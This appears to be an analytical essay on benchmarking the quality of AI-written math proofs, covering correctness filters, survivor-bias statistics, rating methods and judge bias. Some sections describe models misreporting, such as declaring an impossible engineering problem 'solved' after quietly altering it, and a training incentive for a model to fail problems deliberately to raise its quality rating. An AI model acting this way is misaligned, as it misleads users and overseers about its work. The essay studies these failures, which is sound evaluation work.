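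It would also help if models admitted failure. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 in which the model said it couldn't solve the problem. Ren and colleagues gave three strong models instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let them abstain. Under the strictest instructions, the models abstained on 22.5% of problems, and the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but accuracy without the flagged solutions fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. A good filter would have had to catch most of the lost answers anyway, although some honest solutions were lost too.

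### Tests and machine-checked proofs

For programs, the usual filter is a set of tests. Each test runs the program and compares its output with the expected one, so neat code and confident comments don't affect the result. But tests cover only the inputs someone thought of. A sorting program that returns its list unchanged will pass if every test list is already in order. More realistically, a program that ignores a rare case may pass every test, and it will be shorter and simpler than one that handles it. Weak tests can therefore favor the same kind of wrong answer as a lenient judge of proofs.

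Lean is stricter because it checks every step of a formal proof. For the statement as written in Lean, $f$ is practically zero, so by the formula none of the accepted answers are wrong, however weak the model is.

Quality remains a separate question. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) studied it using Mathlib, the largest library of Lean mathematics. Even when Lean accepts a proof, Mathlib's reviewers often send it back because it is hard to maintain or repeats something already in the library. For example, one contributor had rebuilt a result already in Mathlib, and the final version replaced the proof with a single line.

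Caldwell had AI judges score the first and accepted versions of 218 such contributions on five properties, including clear structure and good use of the library. The judges scored each version separately, without knowing that there was another. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gave the accepted version the higher score in 80.8% of cases, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 63.5%. Guessing would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 had also helped to select the contributions, which may have favored it. The verdicts are noisy, but undetected errors in the proofs can't explain them.

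ProofRank couldn't simply adopt this filter, because it rates proofs in ordinary language. Someone would have to translate each proof into Lean, and the translator might supply a step that the original left out. Lean would then accept the translation even though the original proof was incomplete. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) addresses this problem for proofs from Euclid's *Elements*. It uses AI judges to score how faithfully a Lean version follows the original, including whether it covers the same steps and makes the same assumptions. But using AI judges makes false positives possible again.

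### Was it the right statement?

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Gonzalez and colleagues give this as one reason for using human graders. A model may produce a valid proof of a statement that is weaker than the intended one or otherwise different from it, and it takes an expert to notice.

The earlier problem about $2^n$ and $n^2$ shows how this could affect quality scores. Suppose a model translates it as the claim that $2^n > n^2$ for every whole number from 5 to 100. This claim is true, so Lean would accept a correct proof of it. But the proof wouldn't have to deal with 2, 3 and 4, where the inequality fails, so it would probably be shorter than a proof of the full result. The wrong answer would then have the same advantage as before, even with a perfect proof checker.

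Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, accepts that the formal statement may still not be the intended one, but thinks this is the only thing judges should check. He argues that because Lean checks formal proofs automatically, benchmarks such as that of Gonzalez and colleagues put 1,000 hours of expert work into a question that will soon be unnecessary.

This argument is persuasive when the aim is to find out whether a theorem is true. It's less persuasive for a benchmark of readable proofs, because a gap in the text is still a problem for the reader even if a translator can fill it. Judging statements can also go wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) accepts a translated statement if it compiles in Lean and two AI judges both give it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness, so the result still depends on the AI judges.

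A formal statement is much shorter than a proof, and a benchmark needs only one per problem. People could translate ProofRank's 382 problems into Lean once, check the translations carefully, and have every model prove the same statements. A mistranslation would then affect all the models, not mainly the weak ones. Some translations would still contain mistakes, as English problem statements do. One of the three correct solutions that ProofRank's filter rejected was for a geometry problem that someone had reworded badly. The model inferred the intended problem, and the filter marked its solution wrong for making an extra assumption.

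## Does comparing only correct answers bias the comparison in another way?

Even with a perfect correctness check, scoring only correct answers means that models can be scored on different problems. A weak model solves mostly easier problems, so its quality score is based mostly on those, while a strong model's score also covers hard ones. In the ten-problem example, this was enough to give the weak model the better own-solved score. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance in ProofRank, but argue that it does less harm when two models are compared only on problems that both solved.

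Medical statisticians have a similar problem, and their work on it helps to show how far this argument holds.

### Patients who die before the measurement

Suppose a trial compares two treatments by the patients' quality of life after two years, and some patients die before then. Their quality of life at two years is undefined, not just missing, which statisticians call truncation by death. The same problem occurs outside medicine, as Rubin points out in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (2006). A job-training program may raise wages, but people without a job have no wage.

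The simplest analysis compares the survivors of the two treatments. *A matching framework for truncation by death problems* (Zehavi and Nevo, 2021) explains that a patient who survives on one treatment might have died on the other. The two groups of survivors can therefore differ even if treatment was assigned at random. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) gives the example of smoking and memory. Non-smokers are more likely to live until the memory test, so the smokers who reach it may be unusually healthy.

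Rubin shows how badly this can go wrong with an invented population of four kinds of patient. The numbers are average quality-of-life scores.

| Share of patients | With treatment | Without treatment | Effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 700 | +200 |
| 40% | 600 | dies | undefined |
| 20% | dies | 800 | undefined |
| 20% | dies | dies | undefined |

The treated survivors are a mix of the first two groups and average 700. The untreated survivors are a mix of the first and third groups and average 750. The treatment therefore seems to lower quality of life by 50 points, although it adds 200 points for the patients who would survive with or without it.

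Robins proposed in 1986 to study just these patients, the always-survivors. Let $S_1$ be 1 if a patient would survive with the treatment and $S_0$ be 1 if the patient would survive without it. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be the patient's quality of life in the two cases. The survivor average causal effect is then

$$\text{SACE} = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid S_1 = S_0 = 1]$$

In the example, it is 900 − 700 = 200. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026) explain in *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* that this difference is a causal effect, unlike the simple comparison of survivors, because it compares the same people under both treatments.

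But the survivor effect leaves out the 40% of patients whom the treatment saves and the 20% whom it kills. It is also hard to estimate, because each patient receives only one treatment. If a treated patient survives, nobody can tell whether the treatment saved them or they would have survived without it.

Rubin reports that without added assumptions, even a huge trial on this population would only place the effect between −200 and 200. A common assumption is that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. This narrows the range to −150 to 0, which excludes the true value because the assumption is false in this example.

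Scoring death as zero avoids having to identify the always-survivors. But as Zehavi and Nevo note, the result mixes the treatment's effect on survival with its effect on quality of life. Rubin objects that any score for death is a value judgment, and patients differ. A weak 90-year-old may prefer a poor quality of life to death, while an Olympic athlete may not.

### Problems in place of patients

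None of these statisticians discuss benchmarks, but the parallel is close. Each problem corresponds to a patient, the two models to the two treatments, and a failure to a death. Comparing each model's scores on the problems it solved is like comparing the survivors of each treatment, and giving failures a zero is like scoring death as zero. Comparing the models only on problems both solved is like comparing the treatments only in patients who would survive under either one, which is the group that defines the survivor effect.

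Benchmarks have a large advantage over trials here. Both models attempt every problem, so researchers can see which problems both solved. They can then calculate the difference in quality on those problems without assuming what would have happened under the other treatment.

However, comparing GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.5-397B on the problems both solved doesn't measure the quality of GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs on the 245 or more problems that only it solved. Critics raise the same objection to the survivor effect. According to Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, doctors have made little use of it, partly because the always-survivors are often healthier than the whole population for which doctors have to choose a treatment. Similarly, the problems both models solved are easier than the benchmark as a whole.

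Zhao and colleagues propose marginal estimands, measures that cover the whole population and not just the always-survivors. One compares the treatments only over the time each patient would be alive under both. If a patient would live for six months on one treatment and a year on the other, the comparison covers the first six months. A separate measure describes the quality of life during the extra six months, which can be good or very poor. When they reanalyzed a prostate cancer trial, different measures led to different conclusions about the treatment.

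The first measure has no obvious equivalent for proofs, because a problem that a model failed has no earlier period with a valid answer. The second suggests that a benchmark could usefully report the quality of a model's answers to problems that its opponent failed, separately from the shared-solved comparison. These answers could be compared with human solutions, since the opponent has no correct ones. Petrov and colleagues already collected at least one human solution for every problem in ProofRank.

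### Why easy problems count more

The parallel with patients is also inexact because a language model's answers are sampled. The definition of the survivor effect assumes that each patient either would or would not survive a given treatment, but a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Let $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ be the chances that models A and B solve problem $x$ on one attempt. Each model answers separately, so the chance that both solve it is $p_A(x)\,p_B(x)$. If $d(x)$ is the average difference in quality between their correct answers to that problem, a shared-solved comparison over many problems measures approximately

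$$D(A, B) \approx \frac{\sum_x p_A(x)\,p_B(x)\,d(x)}{\sum_x p_A(x)\,p_B(x)}$$

Multiplying the chances is much safer here than in medicine. Zehavi and Nevo describe a similar assumption that, once we know patients' characteristics, whether they would survive one treatment does not help predict whether they would survive the other. No trial can test this, since nobody receives both treatments. For two models that answer the same problem independently, the assumption holds by design.

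Hard problems lose weight under the formula, and how much they lose depends on the opponent. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. Model A always solves the easy ones and solves the hard ones 90% of the time. A strong opponent solves easy problems 100% of the time and hard ones 80% of the time, while a weak opponent solves them 90% and 10% of the time. A hard problem then has 72% of the weight of an easy one when A is compared with the strong opponent, and 10% when A is compared with the weak one.

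Now suppose A's answers score 0.2 higher than either opponent's on easy problems and 0.2 lower on hard ones. A's measured lead is 0.03 against the strong opponent and 0.16 against the weak one. The second lead is about five times as large, although the gap in quality on each kind of problem is the same against both opponents.

One could correct for this by weighting each shared problem by the inverse of its chance of being shared, $1/(p_A(x)\,p_B(x))$, so that hard problems regain their full weight. Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, review this method for medical and economic data and warn that it becomes unstable when the chances are close to zero. If A solves a problem 90% of the time and B solves it 1% of the time, the weight is about 111, and a single lucky proof could decide the comparison. Ding and Li also describe weights that deliberately favor cases well represented in both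 groups. Comparing only problems that both models solved has a similar effect without any weighting.

Researchers can also sample more answers. If a model has even a small chance of solving a problem, enough attempts will produce a correct answer to score, though problems it can never solve will still be excluded. Medical researchers don't have this option when a patient has died. Gee and colleagues sampled 100 attempts per programming problem, and many problems still dropped out.

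### One rating from many sets of problems

With more than two models, there is no single group of shared problems. *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) makes the same point about trials with several treatments, where there are usually many survivor effects of interest. Zhao and colleagues repeat a related warning about following patients over time. The patients who would survive one year on either treatment are not the same group as those who would survive five years, so statisticians should not compare the survivor effects at those two times.

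A Bradley-Terry rating therefore mixes comparisons made on different sets of problems. Suppose models A and B both solve 100 easy and 100 hard problems. A's proofs win 70% of the comparisons with B's on the easy problems, and B's win 70% on the hard ones, so the two models tie overall. A weak model C solves only the easy problems, where its proofs tie with A's and win 70% of the time against B's.

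Without C, A and B have equal ratings. Fitting ratings for all three models together puts A about 65 points above B on ProofRank's scale, because C's comparisons add evidence from easy problems only. If many more models like C were added to the benchmark, A's lead would approach 339 points, the same as if there were no hard problems.

Petrov and colleagues argue that the extra problems solved only by strong models mainly affect the ratings of those models relative to each other, and don't give weaker models credit for problems they failed. That seems right, but the example shows that weak models can also change how strong models rank against each other by adding comparisons on easy problems. This could happen in ProofRank. If GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem that any other model solved, about 43% of its comparisons would be with the seven models that fail more than half of the benchmark.

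### Does difficulty change the order?

The effect matters only if models' relative quality changes with difficulty. To test this, Petrov and colleagues kept only the problems that at least nine of the 13 models had solved and refitted the ratings. Most models solved most of these problems, so the sets of problems used to compare different pairs of models are much more alike. Requiring nine solvers rather than all 13 also prevents the weakest model's failures from determining which problems remain, which was one of Kayser and colleagues' objections to using only problems solved by every model.

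The table shows the rank correlation between the two rankings and how many problems contributed to each rating. For adaptivity, it shows the number of combinations of a problem and a required technique instead.

| Metric | Main ratings | Restricted ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 382 | 131 | 0.995 |
| Computational ease | 382 | 131 | 0.989 |
| Cognitive simplicity | 382 | 131 | 0.956 |
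| Diversity | 115 | 67 | 0.995 |
| Adaptivity | 445 | 77 | 0.984 |

With 13 models, a correlation of 0.995 means that only two neighbors in the ranking swapped places. In the ranking for computational ease, two pairs of neighbors swapped. The 0.956 for cognitive simplicity is equivalent to one model moving three places and two other pairs of neighbors swapping. That isn't surprising when the ratings are so close together.

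This is good evidence that the mix of easy and hard problems doesn't determine ProofRank's order. If weak models ranked where they did because they had solved easier problems, comparing all the models on nearly the same problems should have changed their ranks. The sets still aren't identical. Qwen3.5-397B solved only about 112 problems in total, so its set must lack at least 19 of the 131.

The check is much weaker evidence about quality on hard problems, because it removes them. Some of the agreement between the two rankings is also automatic, because they share many of their verdicts. A problem solved by three models supplies only three pairs of correct proofs, while one solved by nine supplies 36 and one solved by all 13 supplies 78. Judging by the published accuracies, the 131 problems supply at least about half of the comparisons behind the main ratings for conciseness, computational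 ease and cognitive simplicity, though they make up only a third of the benchmark.

A more demanding test would rate the models on the other 251 problems alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 must have both solved at least 170 of these, so the existing proofs would be enough to compare the strongest models. The weakest models would have far fewer comparisons, and there would be almost nothing to rank on problems that only two or three models solved.

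*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar check on coding agents, with an even clearer result. It scored how eight models worked on software tasks, as well as whether their changes passed the tests. The score for how they worked, from 0 to 100, is higher if an agent's steps resemble those of other successful runs and if it moves in a sensible order from reading the code to editing and testing it. GPT-4o had the lowest success rate of the eight, 34.9%, but ranked third by the quality of its successful runs. It might have ranked that high because the tasks it solved were easier.

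Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared the models on the 22 of 47 tasks that all eight had solved at least once. The order stayed the same, with GPT-4o still third. They caution that these tasks don't cover the full range of difficulty, and treat the result as a check rather than a better ranking.

They also found no correlation between a task's difficulty and the average quality of the successful runs on it. But every model could still work less cleanly on hard tasks. The successful runs on those tasks probably come mostly from models with high success rates, and the two models with the highest success rates also have the highest quality scores. The better models' larger share of the runs could therefore hide a decline in each model's quality.

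Sahoo and colleagues then averaged the score over all runs, including failures, which avoids selecting tasks by success. GPT-4o dropped to fourth, scoring 52.8 compared with 53.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the score includes a ten-point bonus for passing the tests, and without it GPT-4o stays third. Averaging over all runs makes more sense for judging an agent's working method than a finished proof, because an agent can work carefully and still fail.

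### Models that solve very few problems

Qwen3-8B, one of ProofRank's two weak baselines, solves 8.1% of the 382 problems, or about 31. Its cognitive simplicity rating is 1324, second only to GPT-5.4, which is rated 1338 and solves about 330 problems. The two ratings are based on different sets of problems. Qwen3-8B's rating shows that its proofs of about 31 mostly easy problems compare well with other models' proofs of the same problems, not that it would find simple proofs of harder ones. The filter also sometimes accepts incomplete proofs, which tend to look simple, and three such errors would affect about a tenth of Qwen3-8B's accepted proofs.

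The small number of proofs also makes the ratings less certain. On conciseness and computational ease, Qwen3-8B's 95% intervals extend about 80 points to either side, compared with an average of about 43 for the main models. On cognitive simplicity, its interval is about as wide as the widest among the main models, and on diversity, two of the main models have wider intervals than Qwen3-8B.

Even the 80 points are probably too few. If each of the 31 proofs meets a proof from all 13 main models, there are 403 verdicts. With an even win rate and no ties, 403 independent verdicts would give a margin of

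$$1.96 \times \frac{400}{\sqrt{403/4}} \approx 78$$

points, close to the published figure. But the 13 verdicts on one proof are not independent, because an unusually wordy proof will lose most of its comparisons. If they carried no more information than a single verdict, the margin would be about 280 points. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between.

This noise is why Petrov and colleagues rated the two baselines separately. In a joint fit, every comparison can move every model's rating, so a few unusual proofs from Qwen3-8B could shift the models it was compared with. With the 13 main ratings frozen, they had to estimate only one new number for each baseline on each metric. Leaving out the correction for position, the new model's strength $\beta$ is the value at which its expected wins equal its actual wins $W$:

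$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{1 + e^{-(\beta - \beta_j)}} = W$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the frozen strength of opponent $j$, $n_j$ is the number of comparisons with it, and a tie counts as half a win.

Freezing also stops a baseline from giving easy problems more weight in the main ratings. In the example with three models, A and B would keep their equal ratings, and C would be rated 162 points above both. C's rating would still come entirely from easy problems. The published interval for a baseline also leaves out the uncertainty in its opponents' ratings.

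## What does scoring only correct answers fail to remove, and what does it hide?

Quality ratings can mislead even when two models are compared only on problems that both solved and every proof is correct. The quality metric may not measure what readers value, and the comparison excludes every problem that either model failed.

### Checking the judge against people

Petrov and colleagues checked GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts by having people compare pairs of ProofRank solutions. Three of the researchers judged 90 pairs, and an outside annotator with experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad judged another 22. They decided which solution was wordier, which needed heavier calculation and which was conceptually more complex. They also judged elegance and insight, which don't affect any rating.

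In pairwise comparisons, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the three authors 85.3% of the time on cognitive simplicity and 82.1% on computational ease. Agreement had been only about 66% on either metric under the abandoned method of grading each proof from 0 to 10.

The table shows how often people agreed with each other. Two identical verdicts count as 100%, opposite verdicts as 0%, and a preference paired with a tie as 50%.

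| Property | Between authors | Outside annotator and authors | All pairs judged twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 57.6% | 59.1% | 58.2% |
| Computational ease | 83.9% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.1% | 81.8% | 80.7% |
| Elegance | 89.0% | 72.7% | 83.0% |
| Insight | 87.0% | 81.8% | 85.1% |

On computational ease and cognitive simplicity, the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. But the outside sample has only 22 pairs, so its 81.8% agreement has a margin of error of up to 16 points. Petrov and colleagues, who know each other and had discussed the project, use it only to check that they weren't unusually aligned. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B come from the authors' verdicts alone.

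How much the judge's remaining errors matter depends on whether they are random. If it reversed 15% of its verdicts at random, a true win rate of 71% would appear as 65%. The ratings would move closer together, but their order would stay the same.

A consistent preference for one model's style would be worse. If it raised that model's win rate from 50% to 55%, the model would gain 80 points, a third of the range on cognitive simplicity. The validation couldn't detect a bias of that size, because each of the 13 models appears in only about 14 of the 90 pairs on average.

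### Do readers care about what the metrics measure?

People agreed less on conciseness than on any other metric. Their 58% agreement is barely above what an annotator could get by calling every pair a tie, since a tie always earns at least half credit.

One pair of solutions shows why the annotators disagreed. The problem is to find every positive integer $k$ for which $2k^3$ has exactly $2k$ divisors. GLM-5's solution restates the problem and gives the same kind of product three different names. Gemini-3.1-Pro's solution has tidier algebra but adds filler, such as the remark that a maximum is "securely achieved". One annotator thought the first solution was wordier, and the other thought the second was. Yet the two models' conciseness ratings predict that GLM-5 would win about 85% of such comparisons.

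Raw length is an even worse guide. Choosing the shorter solution matched the human verdicts 42.3% of the time, while ProofRank's shortening ratio matched them 59.9% of the time. Even 59.9% may overstate the agreement, because the annotators said afterwards that they had often tried to estimate how far each proof could be shortened.

The ratio is reproducible. When Petrov and colleagues shortened the proofs with Grok-4.1-Fast instead of GPT-OSS-120B, the ratings shifted by 4.1% on average and few models changed rank. So the ratio is a stable measure of how much of a proof a language model can remove. It's much less clear that readers would notice when one proof has more removable text than another.

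The other metrics also capture only part of what readers appreciate. The annotators' judgments of computational ease correlated at 0.51 with their judgments of elegance, so one accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Cognitive simplicity correlated at only 0.28 with insight, and conciseness was nearly unrelated to any other property. All the annotators had a strong mathematical background, and a school student might disagree with them about which proof is simpler. Petrov and colleagues suggest repeating the comparisons separately with students, teachers and researchers.

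### Position, length and self-preference

Even among correct answers, a judge may favor a solution for reasons unrelated to its quality. ProofRank's ratings adjust for a solution's position in the prompt, but not for its length. Models with concise proofs tend to rank higher on computational ease, with a rank correlation of 0.58. The judge might favor short proofs, but some correlation is expected anyway because long calculations make proofs longer.

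GPT-OSS-120B may also favor its own answers, since it is both the judge and one of the 13 models it rates. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested it for this bias in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had 12 models judge whether answers met specific requirements, then looked at the requirements the answers had failed. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

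On programming tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's ratio was 6.0, with a 95% interval from 4.9 to 7.2. On instructions that a program could check, such as not using commas, the ratio was 1.3, and its difference from 1 was within the margin of error. On medical conversations, the ratio was 1.0.

The programming result could reflect models' bias toward their own work, but a model that misunderstood a task when writing a program might well misunderstand it again when judging the program. That kind of error would affect ProofRank's correctness filter more than its quality verdicts. But Pombal and colleagues also found that, on the instruction tasks, self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers side by side, as they do in ProofRank.

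ProofRank's results show little sign that GPT-OSS-120B benefits. It ranks eighth of 13 on computational ease and is only two points above the lowest-rated model on cognitive simplicity. A bias toward related models is harder to rule out. Pombal and colleagues found that judges also favor models from their own family, and GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, ranks first on cognitive simplicity. It leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 32 points, equivalent to winning 52% of their comparisons, so even a tiny family bias could account for the lead.

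A majority vote among judges from different companies would help. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel of five reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

### Accuracy lost to brevity

A quality score that counts only correct answers doesn't show how many answers were wrong. This problem is clearest in the results from Petrov and colleagues, who gave 11 models mild and strong brevity prompts. They kept the original ratings fixed and rated each model's new proofs against them. The table shows each change in conciseness beside the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

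| Model | Mild prompt, conciseness | Mild prompt, accuracy | Strong prompt, conciseness | Strong prompt, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +962 | −5.5 | +1807 | −31.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1170 | −0.1 | +1791 | −9.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +742 | −7.9 | +1755 | −19.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +368 | +3.9 | +854 | +5.0 |
| Median of 11 models | +634 | −5.5 | +1114 | −10.9 |

Under the strong prompt, the conciseness ratings of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 rise by almost the same amount, 1,807 and 1,791 points. But GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy falls from 93.4% to 61.7%, so it solves about 121 fewer problems, while GPT-5.4 solves about 36 fewer. The ratings don't reflect this difference because a problem that a model no longer solves is excluded from its comparisons.

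The accuracy figures also change which prompt looks better. The strong prompt is clearly better on conciseness alone, but the mild prompt achieves 57% of the median gain in conciseness with half the median loss of accuracy, which many users would prefer.

Other changes of style usually lowered accuracy less. Asking for less calculation raised the median rating for computational ease by 250 points and lowered median accuracy by 2.3 points. Asking for simpler ideas raised the median rating for cognitive simplicity by only 66 points and lowered median accuracy by 1.8 points. Some losses were much larger than these medians. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost between 11.5 and 17.6 points of accuracy under each of the six style prompts, including those that asked for harder ideas or heavier calculation.

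When Petrov and colleagues asked for several methods in a single response, the average number of distinct methods per problem rose from 1.78 to 2.39, but median accuracy fell by 11 points. The diversity ranking changed almost completely, with GPT-5.6 Sol moving from ninth of the 11 models to first. A low diversity rating therefore describes what a model does by default and is a poor guide to what it can do when asked.

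### How failing could raise a score

A model could also improve its quality rating by answering fewer problems. Suppose the model and an opponent solve the same 80 of 100 problems. The model's proofs are tidy on 40 of these, where it wins 70% of comparisons, and messy on the other 40, where it wins 30%. It wins half the comparisons overall, so the two models have equal ratings.

Now suppose the model declines to answer whenever its proof would be messy. It wins 70% of the remaining comparisons, which puts it 339 points ahead on ProofRank's scale. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, and none of its proofs improve. Giving wrong answers to the 40 problems it declined would have the same effect.

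ProofRank gives models no incentive to fail problems where their correct proofs would be messy, since they aren't told how their proofs will be rated. A developer who trained a model to maximize such a rating would create that incentive. During training, a messy correct proof would lower the rating more than a failed one, so the model could learn to fail on problems where it writes badly.

Publishing accuracy next to each quality rating, as Petrov and colleagues do, reveals this loss. Scoring failures as zero would also reveal it, although that score mostly repeats accuracy. In a comparison of prompts or training methods, the change in accuracy matters as much as the level, because a reader who sees only a final accuracy of 61.7% can't tell that brevity reduced the model's correct answers by a third.

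### Near misses

A yes-or-no filter treats a proof with one small error the same as a page of nonsense. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, argue for grading proofs from 0 to 7 instead, as mathematical olympiads do. Five experts graded 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. The experts used marking schemes that award points for each important step and cap the grade for certain gaps. The researchers then built ProofGrader, an LLM judge that reads a proof with the marking scheme and a reference solution, and takes the median of five grades.

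In a conference presentation, Ma and colleagues describe a proof for the fourth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that had the main ideas right. The experts and the fine-grained judge both gave it 6 out of 7. A judge that could answer only "correct" or "incorrect" rejected it because of one wrong inequality and one false auxiliary claim.

Ma and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no verdict can't separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt, or a fairly good proof from a perfect one. To test whether this matters, they had OpenAI's o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used different judges to pick the best proof for each problem. The yes-or-no judge's picks had an average expert grade of 2.48, while ProofGrader's averaged 4.14. Always picking the best available proof would have given 4.62.

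Grading on a finer scale doesn't explain all of that difference, because ProofGrader also had a marking scheme and five attempts at each grade, and the yes-or-no judge had neither. Without the marking scheme, the fine-grained judge also picked much worse proofs.

For a quality benchmark, the yes-or-no judge may have been right to reject the proof. It did contain a false claim, and accepting such proofs could bring back the original problem. Under one of the marking schemes, a proof that reduces the problem to a simpler case without justifying the step can still get 6 out of 7. Leaving out the justification makes the proof shorter, so if the benchmark accepted every proof with at least 6 points, the omission would again help the model's conciseness or simplicity score.

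One compromise would be to compare proofs, including incorrect ones, only with others of the same grade. This would need very accurate grading, but ProofGrader's grades differ from the experts' by 0.93 points on average, almost the gap between a 6 and a 7. It also sometimes gives too many points to proofs that use sophisticated methods or resemble the marking scheme, even when their central claims are false.

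Labeling the type of error might work better than a single threshold. On the scale that Gonzalez and colleagues used for university-level proofs, a proof with a fundamental logical failure scores 0.25, while one with an oversight in the writing scores 0.9, which is still a pass. A benchmark could accept such oversights but reject every proof that omits a necessary step.

Partial credit is most clearly useful as a replacement for accuracy. Two models may each solve half the problems, but one usually comes close on the rest while the other makes little progress. Their accuracies are equal, and their quality ratings might be too. Average grades would show the difference without including unfinished proofs in the quality comparison.

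### Wrong answers that people believe

The benchmark excludes wrong answers before scoring quality, but users receive right and wrong answers together, without labels. A wrong answer that reads well may do them more damage than one that is obviously wrong.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found both obvious and hard-to-spot errors in a language model's feedback on statistics exams. In one case, the model invented birds and fish in its feedback on a question about owners of cats and dogs. Most students would notice that, and might lose only some time and patience. The more worrying errors were convincing but wrong explanations of statistical concepts, which students could learn without suspecting a problem.

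Recent experiments suggest that people miss many errors. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), 398 participants each judged a set of passages, four of them flawed, with different kinds of access to a chatbot. They found and correctly classified between 38% and 45% of the flaws. Participants with an ordinary chatbot correctly classified 78% of the flaws they found, so they must have found about 49% of all the flaws. A chatbot that unlocked only after people had engaged with the passage raised the share classified correctly to 90%, but people still found only about half the flaws.

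*Is That Clear?* (2026) planted errors in a language model's responses and let participants request changes. Participants named the planted error for 38% of the flawed responses. When the model had asked them clarifying questions first, the figure was 30%, and they were especially likely to miss errors connected to those questions. Participants agreed with a flawed paragraph 24% of the time when they had noticed the specific error, 90% when they had only a vague suspicion, and 92% when they had noticed nothing.

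In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to find the right answer after the chatbot had given a wrong one, though trust helped when the chatbot was right.

These experiments used general text, and none of them compared polished errors with clumsy ones. They show that people often accept errors in readable text, but not how much of that is due to the polish.

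### Noticing a flaw and reporting success

Some wrong answers come with a warning that a careful reader could use. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

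In one problem, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. In the impossible version, a gauge shows the beam's left end moving down by 2.84 millimeters, but the other data imply that it rises by 3.49 millimeters.

Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. The model pointed out the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 it then solved a corrected problem, for example by ignoring the gauge, and reported the original as "solved". Five of those 11 corrections appeared only in the prose, not in the structured part of the reply.

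The same reply can be fairly safe for an engineer who reads all of it and can see what happened, but misleading for software that reads only the status and the numbers. No score for the text alone would show this difference.

Older models gave less warning. Sonnet 5 often did a calculation that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it, while Haiku 4.5 simply used the false gauge reading.

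The evidence is limited because eight of the 12 missed rejections involved the beam problem, and AI raters, not engineers, classified the replies. The rate also isn't stable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 when Yang and Wang tested it again.

When the models could report "flawed" and had to name the defect, Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 under the ordinary format at about the same time. But with the new format, Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 of the 30 valid problems instead of 29, and Opus 4.8 solved 19 instead of 24. A benchmark that counts only rejections of impossible problems would not show this drop, just as a conciseness rating does not show lost accuracy.

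### Scoring persuasiveness as a hazard

The wrong answers that a correctness filter discards could be used for a separate measure of how often they mislead people. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy and $h$ the share of its wrong answers that readers accept. The share of all questions on which the model misleads its readers is then

$$m = (1 - a)h$$

Suppose model A is right 90% of the time, and readers accept 80% of its wrong answers. Model B is right 70% of the time, and readers accept 20% of its wrong answers. Out of 100 questions, readers accept eight wrong answers from A and six from B, although A is much more accurate.

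B still has 24 failures that readers recognize, compared with two for A, and those also waste time. With these numbers, A is the worse choice only if believing a wrong answer does more than 11 times as much harm as recognizing one. That might be true for a medical dose, but probably not for a homework problem.

The closest existing measure comes from Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. Raters first judge whether an answer is correct without seeing any explanation, and then judge it with the model's explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the first verdict was. The score is the average share of correct verdicts with the explanation:

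$$V = \frac{W_a + W_r + R_a + R_r}{4}$$

$W_a$ and $W_r$ are the shares for wrong answers that raters at first accepted and rejected, respectively, and $R_a$ and $R_r$ are the corresponding shares for right answers. Giving each group equal weight prevents a rater who accepts everything from doing well just because the model is usually right. A measure of harm should also report the two terms for wrong answers separately, because better explanations of right answers could otherwise hide the effect of more persuasive explanations of wrong ones.

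Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition-level problems, with and without explanations. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. Each figure comes from only about 150 judgments, so the decrease could easily be due to chance, but there's no sign that the explanations helped.

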